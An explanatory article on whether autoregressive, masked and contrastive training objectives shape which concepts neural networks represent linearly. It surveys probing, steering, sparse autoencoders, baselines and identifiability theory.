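# Does the training objective determine which concepts a neural network represents linearly?

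## Linear representations and the three training objectives

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors called activations. A language model computes one for every layer and every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. In a language model, for example, text runs from negative to positive in sentiment along one direction. This is called linear representation, and the idea that networks generally represent concepts this way is the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis draws heavily on word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

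Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise some quantity, called the training objective. Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. Masked models learn to predict hidden parts of a text from the visible parts on both sides. Contrastive models learn to give similar vectors to matching pairs, such as a photograph and its caption, and dissimilar vectors to non-matching pairs. In Lee and colleagues' table of studies, every example in favour of linear representation comes from an autoregressive model, so it is unclear how much of the linear structure is due to the objective and how much to the data, the architecture or later fine-tuning.

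### One sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small autoregressive models. They wrote film-review prompts of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filled the slots with positive or negative words, and recorded the activations at the adjective. They then computed a direction from these activations in several ways, two of which appear throughout the literature.

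A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which the concept varies. One way to find one is to fit a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from activations. For an activation $h$, the probe computes the score $w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted so that the score separates the labelled examples, and $w$ is the concept direction. Another is to take the difference of means, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The difference of means depends only on these two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe uses every training activation and may find a direction that separates the classes better. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two directions were nearly the same, with a cosine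 similarity of 0.99.

The direction also tracked sentiment in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme scores and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. GPT-4's judgements matched the probe direction 89% of the time and the difference-of-means direction 80% of the time. They also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept direction to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, to change the output. As they made $\alpha$ more negative, the model's continuations of a glowing review became steadily more hostile.

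Finally, they removed a sentiment direction from the activations at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b. On review sentences that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. They found the sentiment direction with a different method, distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for its effect on the output. In a related test on Pythia-1.4b, they swapped the values along a direction between positive and negative reviews. The swap reversed the model's classification in 54% of cases with the optimised direction, but in only about 17% with the direction from either the probe or the difference of means.

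Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to name the concept first. It is a learned dictionary that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few feature vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) describes an encoder that maps the activation to a list of coefficients $z = f_\theta(h)$, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature vectors. Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$, where $\Omega$ penalises using many features at once. An early application, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), trained its dictionaries on 20 million activations from Pythia-70M. The loss rewards good reconstruction with few features, but it does not guarantee that the model itself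 computes with those features.

### Readable, steerable and used

The sentiment study tested several claims that "linearly represented" can mean, and one can be true when another is false. A concept is readable if a linear probe can predict it from activations. It is steerable if adding a vector changes the model's behaviour in the intended way, and used if the model's computation depends on that vector's direction when no one intervenes.

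Lee and colleagues argue that calling a concept linearly readable makes sense only for a given model, layer, concept and dataset. Their example is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying the stone on a square as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A researcher who had tried only the first labelling would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

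The best direction for reading a concept is not always a good one for steering. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. Taking the dot product with $(1, -1)$ recovers $c$ exactly, because it subtracts the noise. But changing $c$ moves the activation only along $(1, 0)$, the direction of the difference of means. Steering along $(1, -1)$ also changes the second coordinate, which does not depend on the concept.

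Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a continuous family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations within a class. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that corrects for noise, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They compared the steering effects at an equal side effect on neutral text, so that no direction could win simply by disturbing the model more. The best probes reached an AUC of 0.96–0.98 (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one), against 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness the ranking reversed under steering: a near-optimal probe direction shifted the model's answers only 21–64% as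 much as the difference of means did. The case of sentiment is less tidy. There the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions in between did better than both, though much of that advantage disappeared once the probing and steering texts matched.

Part of the gap may come from directions that predict the concept but have little influence on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large downstream effect, which improved steering substantially and mostly preserved detection.

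For concepts that matter to safety, the direction found can depend as much on the method as on the concept. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in each of 12 models. Yet at the same layer, the difference-of-means direction computed at the last token was almost perpendicular to the one computed from the maximum over all tokens, and removing the first left the second intact. A single probe therefore doesn't establish that a model has only one harmfulness direction.

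A model can also use a signal without being steerable through it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical errors and found that erasing a readable signal lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the signal was involved in how the model did the task. Adding a fixed vector still did not correct the errors.

Successfully steering a model along a direction does not prove that the model normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three coordinates. Input A has the activation $(2, 0, 1)$, input B has $(0, 0, 0)$, and the output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, so A gives 1 and B gives 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for both inputs. Copying A's component along $(1, 1, 0)$ into B changes B to $(1,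 1, 0)$ and its output to 1, the same as A's. The edit does this by using the difference in the first coordinate to change the second. It leaves the third coordinate unchanged, although that coordinate produces the difference in output in the unmodified model. Removing a direction, as Tigges and colleagues did, is better evidence of use, although a model with redundant pathways may keep working without a direction it normally relies on.

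### What a probe score needs beside it

A high probe score can mean that the probe itself has learned the task. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have no linguistic content, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. On activations from ELMo, an early recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, although both were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech.

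Comparing probes by selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 points to 26.0. A ranking of two training objectives by raw probe accuracy could reverse in the same way.

The natural baseline for testing whether training contributed to a probe's result is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, since a control task cannot show this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared sentiment probes on BERT, a masked model, with probes on 100 random re-initialisations of it. The probes scored well above chance at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable.

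The likely reason is that word identity survives random layers and is enough on its own to predict sentiment fairly well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a similar explanation for AUCs of 0.60–0.68 in untrained copies of three recent models, compared with 0.76–0.84 in the trained ones. SAEs have the same weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on random networks often get interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

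None of this undermines the removal experiment on Pythia, since an untrained network cannot classify reviews and has no accuracy to lose. But it does mean that a comparison of objectives should measure each model's gain over its own untrained copy, because anything already present in that copy cannot be an effect of the objective.

### The losses in one notation

The three objectives have more in common than their descriptions suggest. In each, the network computes a vector $f(x)$ from an input $x$, every candidate answer $y$ has a vector $g(y)$, and a score $s(x, y)$ compares the two. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities over a candidate set $C$:

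$$p_C(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp s(x,y)}{\sum_{y' \in C} \exp s(x,y')}$$

Each loss is then a cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_C(y \mid x)$ for the correct $y$. Write $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the tokens of a text, $V$ for the vocabulary, $M$ for the set of hidden positions, $u_{\setminus M}$ for the text with those positions hidden, and $B$ for the candidates in a training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{autoregressive}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_V(u_i \mid u_{<i})$$

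$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_V(u_i \mid u_{\setminus M})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_B(y \mid x)$$

In masked and autoregressive prediction, the score is the dot product $f(x) \cdot g(y)$. A masked model computes $f(x)$ at the masked position, and an autoregressive model computes it at the last token before the one it predicts. InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, usually scales both vectors to length one and divides their dot product by a constant called the temperature.

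| Objective | Input $x$ | Correct answer $y$ | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | The tokens so far: "He is the" | The next token: "king" | The whole vocabulary |
| Masked | A text with gaps: "He is the ___ of Spain" | The hidden token: "king" | The whole vocabulary |
| Contrastive (InfoNCE) | One half of a pair, such as a photograph | The other half, such as its caption | The match and the non-matching items in the batch |

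A masked diffusion model, which writes text by unmasking tokens in steps, is trained on the masked loss. Training draws a new masking rate $r$ for each text, commonly between 0 and 1, and multiplies the summed loss by $1/r$. Pixel reconstruction, a common way to train image models, hides patches of an image and minimises the squared error $\|f(x) - y\|^2$ between predicted and true pixel values, so it has no softmax and no competing candidates.

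Theories of linear structure start from the dot product at the end of the network. Lee and colleagues stress that the formal results cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The objectives also differ despite their common form. A vocabulary is a fixed list with one learned vector per token, whereas a contrastive model computes its candidates' vectors afresh, and the set of candidates changes with every batch. During training, an autoregressive model gets a prediction error at every token, BERT at about 15% of tokens, and a contrastive model once per pair.

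### Why the question is hard to test

The obvious way to compare the objectives is to probe existing models trained with each one. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) does something close to this, but it studies layers and makes no claim about objectives. It fitted linear probes for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, to five encoders (attention in both directions) and five decoders (attention only to earlier tokens), with shuffled labels as a control. The best layer for a property was in the last fifth of the layers in 0.86% of cases for the decoders and 7.41% for the encoders.

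We can't tell from these models whether next-token prediction causes the difference, for example by making late layers give up general meaning to prepare the next word. The models also differ in size, since the encoders had 304 to 570 million parameters and the decoders 14 to 32 billion. The encoders also had different training objectives. BERT and RoBERTa are plain masked models, DeBERTa-v3 learned to spot replaced tokens, and BGE-M3 and Jina-v3 had contrastive training for search.

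Public models that differ in objective usually differ in most of the following as well:

- The attention pattern. Autoregressive models attend only to earlier tokens, while masked models normally attend both ways.
- The data, including the amount, the languages, the date of collection and the tokeniser.
- Size, in both parameters and activation width. A wider activation gives a linear probe more to work with, whatever the objective.
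- The output head. BERT has an extra nonlinear layer between its last activations and the dot product, and many contrastive image models have a small network there that users discard after training. The activations people probe are then not the $f(x)$ of the loss.
- Later training. Most current decoders have gone through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and older encoders have not.

The results also vary with the method of measurement. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that measuring a word's activations in a sentence rather than in isolation raised median selectivity by 0.112, about as much as the differences between models. Anisotropy, the tendency of activations to point in similar directions, also complicates comparisons based on cosine similarity.

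To isolate the effect of the objective, experimenters would train models from scratch with the same data, tokeniser, architecture, size, output head and optimiser, and change only the loss. They would use several random seeds per objective, because two runs of the same objective also differ. They would give the probes the same inputs, positions and regularisation, and include a control task and an untrained model for comparison. They would also test whether the directions the probes find can be used to steer the model or remove a concept, as well as to read it. Finally, they would have to define "the same amount of training", because a masked model gets far fewer predictions to learn from than an autoregressive one on the same text.

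In autoregressive and masked models, an experiment can only partly separate the attention pattern from the training objective, because the context the model predicts from is part of the objective. An autoregressive model cannot attend in both directions, because it would then see the token it has to predict. A masked model can use left-to-right attention, but it then loses the right-hand context and becomes close to an autoregressive model with gaps in its input.

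## Why prediction with dot products favours linear structure

The dot product and softmax that the autoregressive, masked and contrastive losses share already put some linear structure into the last activation. Take two candidate answers, $y_A$ and $y_B$, and divide their probabilities. The softmax denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{p(y_A\mid x)}{p(y_B\mid x)} = \big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

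The left side is the log-odds of one answer against the other. So a linear probe on $f(x)$ with weights $g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})$ gives exactly the model's log-odds of "king" against "queen", and the same holds for any other pair of tokens. But a concept such as gender involves many pairs, and the formula doesn't require the vector for "king" and "queen" to be parallel to the one for "man" and "woman". Most of the theory concerns when such vectors are parallel, and how much of the geometry of $f$ is determined by the model's predictions.

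### Which objectives share the form

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) defined the family of models in which $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$ over a set of candidates. It showed that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many other models belong to this family. Ordinary image classifiers also belong to it, with $g(y)$ as the column of final-layer weights for class $y$. Contrastive predictive coding, which picks the true patch of an image from a set of distractors, belongs to it too, and its $g$ is a second network that encodes the patches.

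Masked diffusion models also belong to the family, as does InfoNCE, with the restriction that $f$ and $g$ must lie on a sphere. Pixel reconstruction is outside the family, so the results below do not apply to it.

### From latent concepts to parallel vectors

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of next-token prediction to explain why the difference vectors line up. In the model, each token corresponds to exactly one setting of $m$ binary concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The probability of the next token depends only on which concepts the context fixes and their values.

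This model uses lookup tables for the functions $f$ and $g$ instead of a neural network, with a free vector for every combination of fixed and open concepts and another for every token. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure does not depend on a particular architecture. But because the model has no network, it cannot show what an architecture adds.

The tokens $c_{i\to1}$ and $c_{i\to0}$ differ only in concept $i$, and $\Delta_c = g(c_{i\to1}) - g(c_{i\to0})$ is the difference between their vectors. Concept $i$ has a linear representation in the token vectors if every $\Delta_c$ is a positive multiple of the same vector, whatever values the other concepts take. The definition for context vectors is analogous. Jiang and colleagues describe two ways linear representations can arise.

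The first assumes that, in every context that leaves concept $i$ open, the trained model's log-odds for the concept equal its overall log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\hat p(c_{i\to1}\mid x)}{\hat p(c_{i\to0}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(C_i=1)}{p(C_i=0)}.$$

The left side is $\Delta_c\cdot f(x)$ by the formula at the start of this section, and the right side is a constant. So "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with every such context vector. They can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of those vectors, so their projections onto the space the vectors span are identical and therefore parallel.

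The condition holds when the concepts are statistically independent. In real text they are not, since the odds of male against female differ for monarchs, nurses and soldiers, and Jiang and colleagues call the requirement stringent. The theorem also gives no direction for a concept that is on exactly half the time, because the constant is then zero and the projected difference is the zero vector.

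Their second route does without the log-odds condition and relies on gradient descent. Suppose a context fixes the concept as on. Every token with the concept off then has a true probability of zero, which a softmax can approach but never reach. Training can always lower the loss a little by making $\Delta_c\cdot f_{\text{on}}$ larger, and in contexts that fix the concept as off, by making $\Delta_c\cdot f_{\text{off}}$ more negative. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem as the loss

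$$\sum_c \Big(e^{-\Delta_c\cdot f_{\text{on}}} + e^{\Delta_c\cdot f_{\text{off}}}\Big).$$

For each $c$, this is a classification task in which $\Delta_c$ has to separate two points, $f_{\text{on}}$ and $f_{\text{off}}$. By an earlier result, gradient descent on such a task makes the separating vector grow without limit while its direction converges to the one with the largest margin. That direction depends only on the two points, which are the same for every $c$. All the differences $\Delta_c$ therefore end up parallel, however often each token occurs.

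This version holds the context vectors fixed. When gradient descent trains both sets of vectors together, the token differences also line up with $f_{\text{on}} - f_{\text{off}}$ if all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equal in length. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly meet this condition. The same direction then separates contexts by gender and "king" from "queen".

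The proof covers only one part of the loss and only contexts that fix a single concept, and it assumes full-batch gradient descent with unlimited training time. Jiang and colleagues tested the wider claim in simulations with 3 to 7 concepts, randomly chosen dependencies and the complete prediction task. Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 1.00 among tokens, 0.97 to 0.99 among contexts, and 0.97 to 0.99 between the two kinds. The vectors still lined up when some contexts or tokens were missing from training, and when Adam replaced gradient descent.

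Jiang and colleagues then looked for the same alignment between context and token directions in LLaMA-2-7B. To get a context direction, they took the same sentences in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and averaged the differences between their activations. To get token directions, they used word pairs for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish context direction was more similar to the related token directions than to the others, as the theory predicts. The similarities were much lower than in the simulations, which they attributed to the complexity of language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

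This is fairly weak evidence for the gradient-descent argument. A Spanish context raises the odds of Spanish words over French ones, so by the log-odds formula the context difference must have a positive dot product with the token difference in any model that predicts well, whatever the optimiser did. Only a cosine near 1 would be evidence for gradient descent specifically, and the cosines in LLaMA-2 are not near 1.

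Two related analyses support the mechanism under different simplifications. The first, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024), keeps the context vectors fixed but allows each context to have several possible next tokens with different frequencies. For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor" or "lawyer", but never "run". If the context vectors allow a good enough fit, the token weights learned by gradient descent have two parts. One stays finite and sets the correct log-odds among the tokens that occur, while the other keeps growing in the direction that best separates those tokens from the ones that never occur.

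*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) lets the context vectors vary too. In its analysis, the growing part depends only on which tokens can follow a context, so contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge on a single direction, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ. A four-layer transformer showed the predicted pattern after training on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. But its activations had more dimensions (128) than the vocabulary had tokens, and training continued until the loss was within about $10^{-4}$ of its minimum. Language models normally have far more tokens than dimensions, and their training stops long before the loss gets that close to its minimum.

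None of these arguments depends on the context coming before the predicted token. Jiang and colleagues trained their simulated models by hiding random entries of the concept vectors, which is closer to masked than to autoregressive prediction. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect only one of the two objectives to produce linear structure in the last layer. The objectives could still differ in which concepts their contexts determine.

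### What the predictions determine

A separate line of theory studies identifiability, the extent to which a model's output distribution determines its internal representation, regardless of how training proceeds. Suppose two models assign the same probability to every answer for every input. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under one main condition, an invertible linear map turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other.

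The proof takes only a few lines. Equal probabilities imply equal log-odds, so for any two candidates

$$\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big)\cdot f'(x) = \big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

If the activations have $d$ dimensions, choose $d$ pairs of candidates and put the difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L$. This gives $L'^{\top} f'(x) = L^{\top} f(x)$ for every $x$. If both matrices are invertible, then

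$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}.$$

The condition that such pairs exist is called diversity, and it requires at least $d+1$ candidates. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, but an image classifier with ten classes and 512-dimensional activations has too few.

The theorem applies to models that produce the same output distributions from the same inputs. It explains why a linear map might connect the activations of two models trained with the same objective. It does not imply such a map between a masked and an autoregressive model, because they take different inputs and so cannot meet this condition.

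Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely trained models match the theorem, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of activations correlate as strongly as possible. For contrastive predictive coding on small images, the correlation between separately trained models rose with training time, the amount of data and the size of the network. They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did.

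The GPT-2 models have different widths, however, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removed both the equal-width requirement and the diversity condition. Any component of an activation that is perpendicular to all the differences between token vectors adds the same amount to every token's logit, so it does not affect the predictions. Marconato and colleagues proved that if two models have the same output distribution, the parts of their activations that do affect it have the same dimension and are related by an invertible linear map. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

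From this they derived their main result, that under suitable conditions a linear property holds either in all models with a given output distribution or in none. In one example, they append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text. In some models, a flat boundary separates the activations of texts where the most likely next token is "yes" from those where it is "no". If one model has such a boundary, so does every model with the same predictions.

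The result covers properties that Marconato and colleagues define through the part of the activation that affects predictions. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, so it may detect something in the other part that a second model with identical outputs might not have. "All or none" also doesn't establish which of the two holds. The result shows that certain linear properties follow from the distribution a model has learned rather than from accidents of a training run, but the explanation for why a distribution has them must come from elsewhere, such as the optimiser, as above, or co-occurrence statistics.

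### A two-bit example

An invertible linear map preserves less than one might expect. Suppose a model stores two binary concepts, $a$ and $b$, in a two-dimensional activation $(a, b)$, and a second model with the same predictions stores them after the map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix}a\\ b\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}a+2b\\ b\end{pmatrix}.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | First model | Second model |
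|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The probe $(1, 0)$ recovers $a$ exactly in the first model, and the probe $(1, -2)$ recovers it exactly in the second, since $(a+2b) - 2b = a$. The map therefore preserves linear readability.

The angle between the concept directions differs between the two models. In the first model, changing $a$ moves the activation along $(1, 0)$ and changing $b$ moves it along $(0, 1)$, so the cosine between the two directions is 0. In the second model, the directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the cosine is $2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.89$. A researcher who compared cosines would call the concepts independent in the first model and closely related in the second, although the models behave identically.

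Steering at the last layer also still works, as long as the steering vector goes through the same map. The token vectors of the second model are $(A^{-1})^{\top}g(y)$, so adding $Av$ to its activation changes every score by the same amount as adding $v$ does in the first. If all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, the difference of means for $a$ is $(1,0)$ in both models, and it works for steering in both. As a probe for $a$, its AUC falls from 1 in the first model to 0.75 in the second, where it gives $a+2b$. Models that make the same predictions can therefore differ in the gap between good reading directions and good steering directions, which Sadeghi and Becker measured in language models.

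For comparing training objectives, the accuracy of an unregularised probe at the last layer is therefore a safer measure than the angle between concepts. (A penalty on the size of the probe's weights breaks the invariance, because the map can make the required weights larger.) Angles may still be informative if something other than the loss favours particular coordinates. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, for example, gradient descent tends to make the directions of unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular, although a sheared version would have an equally low loss.

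### When contrastive training fixes the angles

Contrastive training can determine more, because in the standard image setting the same network encodes both members of a pair, so $f$ and $g$ are one function. A map that acts as $A$ on $f$ and as $(A^{-1})^{\top}$ on $g$ is then possible only if the two matrices are equal, so $A$ must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. These maps preserve angles, which rules out the shear in the two-bit example.

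Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved something stronger, namely that InfoNCE can recover the factors that generated the data up to a rotation and a constant scale. For an image of an object, such factors might be its position and the colour of the light. The theorem needs all of the following:

- The true factors form a vector $z$ on a unit sphere, and all points on the sphere are equally likely.
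- Given $z$, the factors $\tilde z$ of the matching item follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa z\cdot\tilde z}$. This is roughly a bell curve on the sphere, centred on $z$.
- Different factors always produce different observations.
- The encoder's output lies on a sphere of the same dimension as the factors, and the similarity in the loss has the same form as the true distribution of pairs.
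- The encoder is differentiable, flexible enough to match that distribution, and reaches the minimum of the loss.
- The number of non-matching examples goes to infinity.

The proof has three steps. With infinitely many non-matching examples, the loss becomes, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of $\tilde z$ given $z$ and the distribution that the encoder implies. At the minimum, these distributions are equal, so the dot product of two encoded vectors is proportional to the dot product of the true factors. Finally, a map between spheres that preserves dot products up to a constant must be a rotation or reflection with a change of scale.

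Real images don't meet these conditions, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested what happens without them. They generated data from ten known factors with a random neural network, trained an encoder on the data with the contrastive loss, and used linear regression to predict the factors from the encoder's output. When the data met every distributional assumption, the regression explained 99.4% of the variance in the factors, compared with 67% when it used the raw observations. It still explained 98.1% to 99.9% when the distribution of factors, the distribution of pairs or both were wrong. Performance dropped sharply only when the factors as a whole were more concentrated than the matching pairs, because matching pairs then looked like non-matching ones.

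Linear regression would have succeeded after any invertible linear map, including one that changes angles, so these scores support linear readability but do not test the claim about angles. When users discard part of the model after contrastive training, the theorem applies to the output of the discarded part, not to the activations they keep.

The similarity function also affects how precisely the network recovers the factors. If the loss uses an $L^p$ distance with $p \geq 1$ and $p \neq 2$ instead of the dot product, and the factors fill a suitable bounded region such as a box, a network that minimizes the loss represents each factor in its own coordinate, up to order, sign and scale. A dot product has no preferred axes, so it cannot separate the factors in this way. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* examines how far classifiers trained on human labels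 recover the factors.

### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Two trained models never have exactly the same output distribution, so the identifiability theorems are useful only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly equal predictions without having nearly equivalent activations. They measured how close the predictions were with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected difference in log-probability between two models, which is zero when their predictions are identical.

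Their construction starts from a model in which each input's activation is closest in direction to the vector of its correct label. A second model swaps the positions of the label vectors and moves each cluster of activations along with its label, so the cluster for "truck" might now lie next to "horse" instead of "ship". If the label vectors are long, both models give nearly all the probability to the correct label and differ only in how they divide the rest. In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their activations stayed at about 0.001, near the minimum of zero.

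The trouble arises because the identifiability proof uses the log-odds of enough pairs of answers to span the whole space, including pairs in which both answers are very unlikely. KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, so it is barely affected by whether a model gives "spaceship" a higher probability than "chair" for a picture of a cat. The same problem arises in next-token prediction, because only a few tokens are plausible in most contexts.

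Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in practice. They trained two image classifiers with two-dimensional activations in the same way on the CIFAR-10 dataset. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the models' activations was only 0.55. In one model, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so they were not close in distribution. The result therefore shows only that equal performance does not guarantee similar activations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes, and activations may be more similar across larger models.

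Nielsen and colleagues then constructed a distance for which closeness does imply similarity. Its main term compares the log-probabilities that the two models give to a label $y$ across inputs:

$$\max_y \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}$$

Here $\psi(y;p)$ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log-odds of $y$ against a fixed reference label. The full distance adds a matching term for the reference label, the same comparison with inputs and labels exchanged, and small terms for differences in scale. Because the distance takes the maximum over labels, an unlikely label counts as much as a likely one. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and both models satisfy a form of diversity, the theorem bounds the dissimilarity of their activations, after a linear map it specifies, by $2d\varepsilon$.

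Dissimilarity on this scale runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2d)$. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, that is about 0.00065, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart to meet the condition. More encouragingly, networks with wider hidden layers had smaller distances between their output distributions and more similar activations on a synthetic task. This agrees with what Roeder and colleagues saw. How closely rotations and other linear maps match real language models has to be measured directly.

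### A guarantee for linear probes

The results so far concern vectors for tokens or hidden factors, but most probes predict a label that someone has chosen, such as whether a word names a place. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) proves a bound on the error of such a probe. The bound covers both autoregressive models, which predict from the preceding tokens, and masked models, which predict from the visible tokens on both sides.

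The idea is to treat the tokens that could fill a position as evidence for the label. After "traveled to", many place names are plausible, and their combined probability is evidence for the label "location". If words that suggest the same label occur in similar contexts, accurate prediction gives them similar vectors, all close to some average $\bar g$. Then

$$\sum_{v} s(v)\,e^{f(x)\cdot g(v)} \approx e^{f(x)\cdot\bar g}\sum_v s(v),$$

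where the sum runs over the words that favour the label and $s(v)$ measures how strongly each one does. The logarithm of the right side is a linear function of $f(x)$ plus a constant. The softmax denominator is the same for every label and cancels when the probe compares them, so a linear probe can do the job.

The bound applies to the probe's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible classifier with the same context. Up to a constant factor, this is at most

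$$\left(\frac{K_1}{n} + \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho} + \frac{D^4B^4}{16} + K_2\delta\right)^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}.$$

The first term shrinks as the number of labelled examples $n$ grows. The second depends on the model's prediction error $\varepsilon$ and on $\rho$, the smallest total evidence that any context provides. In the third, $D$ bounds the distance between the vectors of words that favour the same label, and $B$ bounds the length of the activations. The fourth contains $\delta$, the mismatch between the evidence from plausible tokens and the true probabilities of the labels. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants, and $\beta$ is larger when near-ties between labels are rarer.

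More labelled data reduces only the first term, and the bound depends heavily on $\delta$. $\delta$ is small for a property that strongly affects which tokens fit a position, as place names do. For a property that has little effect on which tokens fit, $\delta$ can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing, even for a model that predicts perfectly. A probe may still succeed in that case, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

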